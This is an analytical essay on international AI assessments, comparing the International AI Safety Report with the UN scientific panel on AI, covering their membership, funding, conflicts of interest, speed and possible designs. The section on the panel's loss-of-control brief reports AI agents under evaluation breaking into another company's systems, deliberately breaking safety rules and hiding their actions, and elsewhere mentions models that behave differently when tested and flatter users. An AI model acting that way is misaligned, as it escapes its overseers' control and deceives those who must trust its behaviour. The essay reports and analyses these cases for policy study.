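| Scope | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Frequency | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs whenever the panel wants |
| Review | Advisory panel and outside contributors | Members only for the first report, with wider consultation to follow |
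| Funding | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Dissent | Writers describe disagreements in the text | The panel has to document disagreements, but its first report gives a "broad consensus" |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries present and the European Union supported a report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 for a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before one in Delhi. Officials at these summits therefore have a recent report, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol do. But the summits set no binding limits that officials could tighten in response to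 new findings.

A short update in October 2025 covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and another in November covered safeguards.

The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts worked on it. It covers only general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, and recommends no policies. The report concluded that AI was improving faster than many experts had anticipated and that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. It described methods of managing those risks as improving but still insufficient.

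Governments have much less control over the *International AI Safety Report 2026* than over an IPCC summary. According to the report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A government that nominated an adviser may therefore have some reason to trust the report, but it can't delete any of the text.

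Of the thirty countries that nominated advisers for the first edition, only the United States dropped out, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the second. China, India and Saudi Arabia stayed. The American departure did less immediate damage here than at the IPCC, because Britain was paying for the secretariat and the report did not need American approval. It may still weaken the report's authority with American officials, who oversee most of the companies that build the systems it describes.

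Dependence on one sponsor is a greater danger, as the case of the Office of Technology Assessment shows. IISD notes that the secretariat is part of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models. The institute therefore supports an assessment of its own field of research. This need not bias the writers, but they will sometimes have to judge the institute's work.

At the Delhi summit, Bengio pledged continued support for such reports, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). If the series keeps to its pattern, the third edition should appear in early 2027. It would be the first since the UN panel began publishing, and readers may start to ask why they need both.

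### How the UN chose forty experts

A temporary advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a UN panel in 2024. Governments committed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which, like the panel, cannot regulate anyone. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society at which the panel presents its report.

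Governments reached consensus partly because the resolution was vague and left a lot out. They could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work. Rich and developing countries were split over government influence on the panel, though Oweke recounts that nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role to administrative and logistical support, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money and sometimes give self-serving advice.

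Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements the most inclusive approach to governing AI so far, but also "mostly powerless". Assessment bodies normally lack power. The paper's concern about funding was more serious, because the UN office that would run the secretariat expected to depend on voluntary contributions, possibly including some from technology companies.

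More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during a five-week open call in autumn 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the selectors looked first at expertise, then at the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country may have more than two members. On 4 February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 19 women and 21 men, including two each from China, Germany and the United States, and eight from African countries. As with the IPCC, members do not always work in their countries of nationality. For example, Adji Bousso Dieng, the Senegalese member, is a computer scientist at Princeton.

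The General Assembly appointed all 40 later that month by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership supported the list.

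The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

This misdescribes the panel's powers, since the panel can't regulate anything and isn't allowed to prescribe policy. But an assessment can influence regulation without prescribing it, and Chatham House hoped the new bodies would produce powerful but non-binding norms. A government that wants as few rules as possible therefore has reason to oppose such a body. The United States objected to having the UN do this work at all, so better science or a fairer process would probably not have changed its vote. The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took their seats anyway, because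 members serve in a personal capacity.

### Members' interests and missing rules

Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) names two people with such jobs, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Four members out of 40 can't outvote the rest, and they may know things about the most advanced systems that academics don't. The ozone treaty's technology panel has relied on company engineers for the same reason. People at other factories could test many of those engineers' claims, but few outsiders can check what a company says about an unreleased AI model. Oweke also points out that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

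The panel has some protections against outside influence. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As UN "experts on mission", they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the panel doesn't appear to have published members' declarations, or a rule on what happens when a member has a stake in the subject, so outsiders can't see whether these protections work.

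In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are hard to avoid in AI safety, where a small number of wealthy people have funded both companies and their critics. A public register could have disclosed these ties in February, before a newspaper presented them as an exposé.

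The panel's funding is also only partly disclosed. Its first report acknowledges support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology-industry wealth. Tucker and colleagues object that the report doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind, but they stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. No AI company is on the list, which should ease Chatham House's fear for now. The panel's members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal, so they have to fit the work around their jobs.

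The resolution also doesn't set out how the panel should agree its rules of procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary settles how to choose authors, review drafts and take decisions. Oweke explains that the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out such rules for themselves. This gives the panel more freedom than the new chemicals panel, whose governments are still arguing over its rules. But the UN panel does not seem to have published any rules, so readers can't tell whether it followed them.

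Oweke reports that governments did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and hoped to draw on several agencies instead. As a compromise, that office coordinates a secretariat with staff from other agencies. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, but nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the first report, and three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft it. The drafters answer to the panel on content and to the university on everything else.

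### A first report in under four months

The panel's members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs on 3 March. The members met in person for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after it first met, whereas the IPCC's latest volume on physical science took more than four years.

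This speed made the report unusually current. It cites a news story dated 1 June, a month before publication. By the formula for the age of evidence, the evidence in a yearly report with a one-month lag would be about seven months old on average, compared with more than two and a half years for the ozone panel's assessments.

The panel gave up outside review to achieve this. Its account of the process mentions only exchanges among members, and says the report lays a foundation for consulting external experts. The report also shows small signs of haste. The disclaimer says that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous", and the reference list includes some papers twice.

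The report covers seven areas, from science and jobs to human rights and child safety. It mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. It also emphasised inequality. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Current models work well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. In one test, a machine translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

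In a section on gaps in the evidence, the panel lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence. Economists don't know whether AI's gains on particular tasks will add up to faster growth, or how AI will change the number and quality of jobs. Studies suggest that AI is making it easier to develop biological weapons, but the size of this danger is poorly understood. There is also little evidence on whether the more than 40 kinds of governance instrument in use work. Listing these gaps helps governments decide what to measure and makes it harder to accuse the panel of overclaiming.

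The panel left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks because the resolution excludes military AI from the panel's mandate. This exclusion may help the panel keep the support of rival powers, just as UNSCEAR's narrow mandate helped it survive the Cold War. But the panel will find this boundary much harder to keep to than UNSCEAR did, because hospitals and armies can often use the same AI model.

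Bengio's two roles also affect how much weight to give agreement between the two assessments. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act without enough evidence or wait until it may be too late. The UN report is broader and has many other authors and sources, but its agreement on this point adds little because it repeats the Safety Report.

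### Objections to the report

The panel's mandate requires it to document disagreements as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues complain that it obscured the disagreements, leaving only a disclaimer that no member had to endorse every point. From that disclaimer, a reader can't tell whether two members doubted the passage on jobs or fifteen doubted the passage on losing control. The list of gaps partly answers this complaint, but it covers what nobody knows, not where experts have looked at the same evidence and reached different conclusions. There must have been some disagreements of that kind among 40 members from so many fields.

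Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies on developers and organisations close to them for many of its claims about capabilities. The blog flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives the example of a box on dangerous cyber capabilities, which takes its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic web pages and a blog post by someone who took part in an Anthropic project.

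This criticism applies strongly to the report's claims about the most advanced models and less to the rest of it. For its findings on medicine, for example, the panel cites randomised trials in academic journals. For its estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it draws on METR, a non-profit that evaluates models but does not develop them. METR does, however, need companies' cooperation to test their newest models. Sometimes the developer is the only source, but the panel could have said so in one sentence beside the claim.

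The third complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* is that the report gives more attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of prominent panel members. The report's eight headline findings only partly support this. Two are about the growth of capabilities and the rise of agents, while most of the others deal with concentration, unequal access, misinformation and human rights. But the paper is right that the panel gives no method for choosing or ranking its subjects. By contrast, IPCC governments argue over report outlines in public, which is slow and political but leaves a record.

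(One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so this is not opposition to its existence.)

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) concentrates on the definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also omits the phrase, but says that AI systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel's definition says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio argues that this makes AI look like a force of nature, and that countries without researchers of their own will copy the definition into policy. He also points to a sentence saying that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a habit of flattering users, even though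 companies trained and released those chatbots. He contrasts this with the IPCC, which states that people cause global warming.

A definition doesn't have to name a manufacturer, because readers already know that companies make the product. The panel also writes elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, which Salvaggio quotes with approval. His criticism is stronger against the sentences about chatbots, where officials would have known whom to regulate if the panel had named the company. But if systems sometimes behave in ways that their developers neither intended nor can explain, attributing all behaviour to deliberate choices would be inaccurate too.

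The panel also came close to recommending policy. It proposed a Global AI Fund, which the UN would help run, to address the concentration of AI, and Tech Policy Press published a criticism of the proposal. The panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments and developers. This may be sensible, but a panel with a UN secretariat will find it hard to convince the American government that it reached the idea independently.

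### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' activity lasted from May to July, so the panel assessed it within about two months of its end. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. This is a better foundation than one company's announcement, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had different interests in how the incident was portrayed and METR was a third source.

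The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had warned that this could happen when three conditions coincided: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that permit it. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, the panel concluded that all three had coincided in a real system outside the laboratory.

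The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that agents trained with today's methods can develop their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. People stopped the agents this time, but the panel thought this gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one was. It also did not recommend policies, though it described methods from aviation, nuclear power and other risky industries that governments might adapt.

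The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates alongside the earlier versions. The brief seems to have had no outside review before publication, and Oweke had already warned that briefs would receive less scrutiny than annual reports. Keeping old versions available is a good substitute for some of that review, because readers can see what the panel corrected. It helps less when a minister reads the first version in September and never returns to it. By early December, the panel appeared not to have updated the brief or published anything else of importance.

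Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this incident and treated it as a problem of AI agents. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, taking harmful shortcuts because they gave it a fixed goal and weak limits. They want the emphasis on the company's conduct and legal liability, which they think would justify action without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

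This dispute is partly about wording. The agents could have done what their training rewarded and still had goals that conflicted with what OpenAI wanted, because a developer can reward the wrong thing by mistake. The panel also explained in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from companies' deliberate choices about training and deployment. The note partly answers Salvaggio's objection from July, whether or not he prompted it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson reply that the panel then did not follow its own caution, for example when it wrote that agents had "willingly" risked their reward for the benefit of the group.

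They also criticise how the panel handled disagreement. In its brief, the panel reported that some experts think human extinction from AI is plausible, that others dismiss it as very unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This is close to the presentation of competing views that all three had asked for in July, but now they would have preferred the panel to avoid the contested claim altogether. A panel whose job is to assess risks can hardly do that, although it can take care not to let the most frightening possibility dominate its assessment.

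Their best point is about liability. The panel described liability law as one established way to make those responsible pay, but raised difficulties such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. These difficulties are real, but courts deal with them in other industries. An official could conclude from the brief that the main remedy was more research on training methods, when an ordinary law about negligent testing might solve part of the problem sooner.

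### What governments have done with the findings

Governments had only five days with the preliminary report before its first audience met. The panel published it on Wednesday 1 July, and the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva the following Monday. Most delegates can only have had time to read the summary of the report, which cites 386 references. UN News described the meeting as two days of wrestling with how to regulate a technology that changes faster than the rules. The report may have given delegates some common facts, but a ministry would need more time to change its position because of it.

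The panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the brief came out. This attention is a weak sign of authority, and it could cause trouble for a panel that has to stay out of military matters.

A prominent chair can raise or lower trust in a panel. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Bengio saying that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating how AI develops, and calling for a "coordinated international and democratic approach". Many governments would agree with him, but a government that already suspects the panel of wanting to regulate AI will take his remarks as confirmation, even though he was not presenting a finding.

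The International AI Safety Report has had longer to find users. A web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, last updated June 2026), presents the findings and names the Australians who contributed. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, publicly discussed the report with the head of Britain's AI Security Institute at the Delhi summit. Australia and Singapore had both nominated advisers, which fits the idea that governments listen to work they took part in. It is equally possible that they nominated advisers because they were already interested.

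Neither body has yet passed the more demanding test of a government relying on an unwelcome finding. No country is clearly known to have changed a law, dropped its own review or given up a negotiating position because of either one. This means almost nothing for the UN panel after five months and slightly more for the Safety Report nearly two years after its first full edition, though influence on laws often takes longer than that and can be hard to trace.

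The clearest result so far is that the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has refused to support the two assessments. It backed the first Safety Report but declined to back the second, and it voted against the UN panel's members. Both bodies could survive without American support, since American companies supplied much of the evidence they used and other governments can still act on the findings. But both now depend on what those companies disclose by choice or under other countries' laws.

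The next test for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will be its next annual report, which will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. By then, the panel will have had more than a year to consult outside experts and publish its rules. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, and the panel members' terms end in February 2029.

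## Whether the climate panel model fits AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and several others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety modelled on the IPCC. Their outline, published by the Carnegie Endowment, left open how to fund such a panel, win broad international support and keep it out of politics. Two years later the UN created a panel of its own. Both critics and supporters called it an "IPCC for AI", according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from AEI, an American free-market think tank.

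The comparison with the climate panel is loose, because the UN AI Panel has no plenary and no line-by-line approval. But people who make it usually mean that what worked for climate should work for AI, and that argument depends on five premises.

1. Governments disagree about AI partly because they disagree about facts that a panel could settle.
2. Independent experts can examine the evidence.
3. Knowledge changes more slowly than reports appear.
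4. Some international forum will use the findings.
5. The leading AI powers will accept the panel.

### Facts and interests

Some disagreements about AI are factual. The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but experts have not agreed on what those are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and compared two leading approaches, neither of which is ready for wide use. A panel could track which methods work, and a regulator could then require companies to use the better ones.

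Putting a number on the risk is harder. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. This method works when engineers can list in advance the main ways a machine can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can list these for a general-purpose AI system. Ho and colleagues also worry that an AI panel of government nominees would lack an established discipline like climate science to protect it from political interests.

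Even so, a panel could tell governments what evidence would settle a dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti about tests for dangerous abilities. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. He suggests a randomised trial to see whether non-experts get further with the model's help.

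Governments may also view AI differently because it has affected their countries differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect, so a Danish minister who thinks American fears are exaggerated may be right about Denmark.

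Other disagreements are about interests. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the American representative talked about economic and strategic competition, while China's asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. No finding about AI would have reconciled those two positions. Experts can also accept the facts but dislike the emphasis. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Ireland's representative found the general tone of the interim version of the first International AI Safety Report "excessively negative".

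The premise is also stronger than the argument needs. A ministry without AI specialists may have no view of the facts, and a reliable summary would help it whether or not governments disagree.

### Evidence that companies hold

IPCC authors work mainly from published papers. In AI, private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025 and know the most about them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that developers largely design the tests of their models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have also begun to restrict access to models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, so most outsiders can't examine the strongest systems, even by paying for access. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, so even an honest company's results could mislead.

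Researchers can study much of an AI panel's subject without asking a company's permission, for example by surveying teachers, following patients or trying out a public chatbot in Tigrinya. A review like the IPCC's would suit that evidence well, but it would suit evidence on loss of control much less.

Governments could make more of the evidence available by giving outside examiners a legal right to access models. With "black-box" access, an examiner can only use the model as a customer would. Deeper access lets the examiner inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it. The panel describes one technique that needs deeper access, a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal to leave routine tests to private firms and give the most sensitive ones to public bodies with security clearance. A panel with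 members from rival powers would be very unlikely to get that clearance, so it would have to rely on summaries it couldn't check.

Government testing institutes can supply such summaries. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. Most governments would then have to accept American or Chinese results for the leading models. The British institute has also warned that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

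Incident reporting would produce evidence that is easier to publish. The EU will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems there to report serious incidents, and the OECD and MIT keep databases of AI incidents. These records cover what has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to dangers that have not yet caused harm. They are also likely to miss incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer knowing.

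Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which would collect companies' data, remove commercial secrets and publish the rest. Companies might cooperate if the law required them to report and protected those that did so honestly. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheaper arrangement, in which national governments do most of the data collection and analysis and the UN combines their reports. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way. But most governments lack the technical staff to do the same for AI, and those that have the staff could leave out findings that would embarrass their own companies.

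Incident reports and published test results are probably the most useful to a panel, because its readers could check them too. But answering the most important questions about the strongest models probably requires deep access, and whoever gets it will usually have to keep some of the findings secret. None of these remedies would give an AI panel the kind of evidence that climate scientists routinely have.

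### What doubling every four to seven months means

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. "Length" means the time a human expert would need. If doubling takes *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. The table shows this factor for periods equal to the age of the evidence in two kinds of report, and for two longer gaps.

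| Time elapsed | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (average age of the newest evidence in a yearly report with a one-month lag) | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 4.5 years (the same average for the IPCC's volume on physical science) | About 210 times | About 11,600 times |
| 6 years | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

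Suppose that AI agents could manage tasks that take a person one hour when a six-year assessment began. By the end, they would be managing tasks that take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, at the slower rate, and more than 130 years of full-time work at the faster rate. The second figure is mainly a reason not to extend the curve that far. The panel's chart shows that the doubling time has already changed once, from 6.6 months before October 2024 to 4.6 months since then. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports that the panel said progress could also slow if energy or good training data run short.

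The estimate is also narrow. The panel attributed it to "one study" of "certain software tasks", but the Express Tribune left out both qualifications and reported that AI's task complexity was doubling. An agent's danger and usefulness also don't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle. An agent that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as likely to help someone build a weapon, and a hospital won't adopt it eight times as fast.

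How quickly a report goes out of date depends on the finding. According to the panel's July report, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, so a report that quotes a score like this can mislead readers within a year. A trend stays useful longer than a score, because readers of an old report can use a doubling time to estimate the current level, as long as the trend holds. Findings about jobs or schooling may change slowly because researchers need years to collect the data, so publishing on those subjects every few months would add little.

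By this calculation, a six-year cycle is too slow for findings about what AI can do, and even a yearly report will often be one or two doublings behind. A panel could update its chapter on capabilities every few months without rewriting the whole report, and keep the chapters on society on a slower schedule that allows more time for outside review.

### Who would use the findings

The ozone panels report to governments that have numerical limits to adjust. No AI treaty gives a panel a similar audience. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but sets no numerical limit on what developers may build. The AI summits and other declarations have produced non-binding promises. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, calls the effects of the summits' agreements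 and pledges uneven and unclear.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting an adjustable limit. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the EU can revise that figure as the technology changes. A panel's findings could inform the revision, but the new figure would apply only in the EU market.

Several groups have proposed treaties that would give an assessment body more to do. Most would set a threshold for the computing power that developers use to train a model and regulate anything above it. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold, which is much like what the parties to the Montreal Protocol do. Scholefield and colleagues'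 own proposal would require audits above a threshold and let a network of government institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

No government has to follow any of these proposals, and there are good reasons to doubt a treaty will come soon. The ozone negotiators dealt with a few chemicals whose makers could sell something else. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount a given ability requires. Two researchers think a threshold would need revising as often as every couple of months, while even the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments take six months to become binding. The United States, China and the EU also regulate AI differently and compete over it.

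A forum may still develop. Oweke points out that governments could use their coming review of the Global Digital Compact to begin negotiating a legal instrument on AI, or decide that the panel and the Global Dialogue are ineffective and close them. Meanwhile, more than eighty countries are working on AI strategies or laws, and their ministries can use an assessment without waiting for a treaty. The IPCC also published its first report before there was a climate treaty.

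### The American no and the Chinese yes

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against and China voted in favor. American opposition matters more than most because institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world.

According to the United Nations, the American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted". A different design might address that objection, but not her government's objection to the UN doing this work at all. In the 1980s, by contrast, American agencies backed an intergovernmental climate panel partly because it gave governments control over the experts. The UN AI Panel gives governments much less control.

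China's vote is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. The panel can't inspect or restrict Chinese developers, so China gave up very little by supporting it. China also asked for an emphasis on capacity-building, which would bring the panel closer to what developing countries want. Nobody yet knows whether China would accept a finding that one of its own companies' models was unsafe. The same caution applies to America's allies and Russia, which also voted in favour, as Newsday reported. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominated expert had a conflict of interest.

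AEI argues that if the United States or China pulls out, any UN resolutions on AI will be "effectively impotent". This is a serious problem for a regulator but a smaller one for an assessment body, because American companies also sell to countries that may rely on the panel's findings. American refusal probably does the most damage by limiting the panel's access to evidence, because most leading developers are American and the American government is in the best position to make them share what they know.

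The premises about forums and great powers would also have fit the IPCC poorly in 1988, since it had no treaty to report to and some of its American supporters hoped to delay action. But its authors could read the research, and the science changed slowly enough for a report to stay useful for years. AI differs from climate most in the secrecy of the evidence and the speed of change, so a new design should be judged mainly on how well it addresses those two problems.

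### Four designs and what they give up

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would give governments a limited say. Morse, Trager and Lall work with the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and wrote the proposal before the UN had settled its own design. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to governments or companies would write a yearly report, drawing on four working groups. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states.

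This rule would have helped in Berlin in 2014, when a few governments got country groupings removed from a climate summary by refusing their consent. Under the Oxford proposal, they would have needed 27 votes or had to settle for a footnote. But the council would also approve the final report by two-thirds, so 14 states could apparently block approval of the whole report. And 27 states could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections, whereas IPCC authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters. The design trades some scientific control for political support. It is faster than the IPCC, but beyond regular meetings with an industry council, it does little to make secret evidence available.

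Pouget and colleagues doubt that one body can be fast, rigorous and inclusive, so they recommend two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved as in the IPCC, while independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI for another host. They considered several possible hosts for the yearly report, including the network of government AI institutes, which had expertise but few member countries; the OECD, which many see as a club of rich nations; and the International Science Council, whose funding is less reliable. They rejected UNSCEAR as a model because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

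With two reports, there is no single message, and a government that dislikes one can quote the other. The slower report would also be badly out of date on capabilities. Governments instead chose to create a fast panel at the UN, led by scientists. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this because it might weaken the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Governments now have two independent yearly reports under the same chair, and no slower report that they negotiate themselves.

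A scientific society could also lead. Bommasani wants the AI conference NeurIPS to do so because it already brings together much of the field. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He thinks the AI summits are too political for this work. At the 2023 summit, the American vice president talked about the full range of AI risks. At the 2025 summit, her successor said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

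NeurIPS could probably act quickly, and many of its members know the newest systems well. But governments would have no part in the process, and the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this dependence in much the same way it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can decline to review a colleague's paper, but the main sponsors help fund the whole conference. AI researchers are also not the best judges of how AI affects wages or children.

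The least ambitious option is to repair the existing panel. Tucker and colleagues ask how the UN AI Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel could answer much of this by publishing its methods for choosing subjects, weighing evidence and recording disagreement. Britain similarly urged members, on the day they were appointed, to agree on their operating procedures and make them public. Donors could pay into a ring-fenced fund without being able to direct the money or take it back.

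These repairs would take some of the unpaid members' time and might drive away a few donors who want conditions on their money. They wouldn't give the panel access to any company's files or change the American vote. But the panel can publish its methods without waiting for governments to agree, and every other design would need the same rules.

### Doing without a global panel

AEI doubts that a UN panel is worth having. It argues that international bodies that seek consensus are too slow to keep up with AI, and that the UN can't enforce anything and depends on member states for funding, above all the United States. It also objects that the panel mixes research on safe AI with the goal of spreading AI's benefits fairly.

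Some of these objections now look weak. The panel's first report came out quickly because governments didn't have to agree on the text, and the American government was not among its donors. Enforcement matters little to a body that only assesses. The objection about mixed purposes is stronger, because a panel that has to cover advanced AI, farming, schools and minority languages may examine none of them in depth.

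There is also a more moderate case against a single authoritative panel. Ho and colleagues thought the pace of AI might call for "less institutionalized" groups of advisers with less political authority. Others would rather strengthen the many bodies already working on AI, including the OECD, the standards organisations and the government institutes. Each could cover what it knows best, and the failure of one would not stop the rest. A country with its own testing institute might do quite well this way.

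Most countries have no such institute. The UN AI Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Without a global panel, their ministries would have to choose among reports by companies, groups of rich countries and foreign governments, with few specialists to judge them. The case for a panel rests mainly on helping countries like these, since the United States and China can study AI without the UN.
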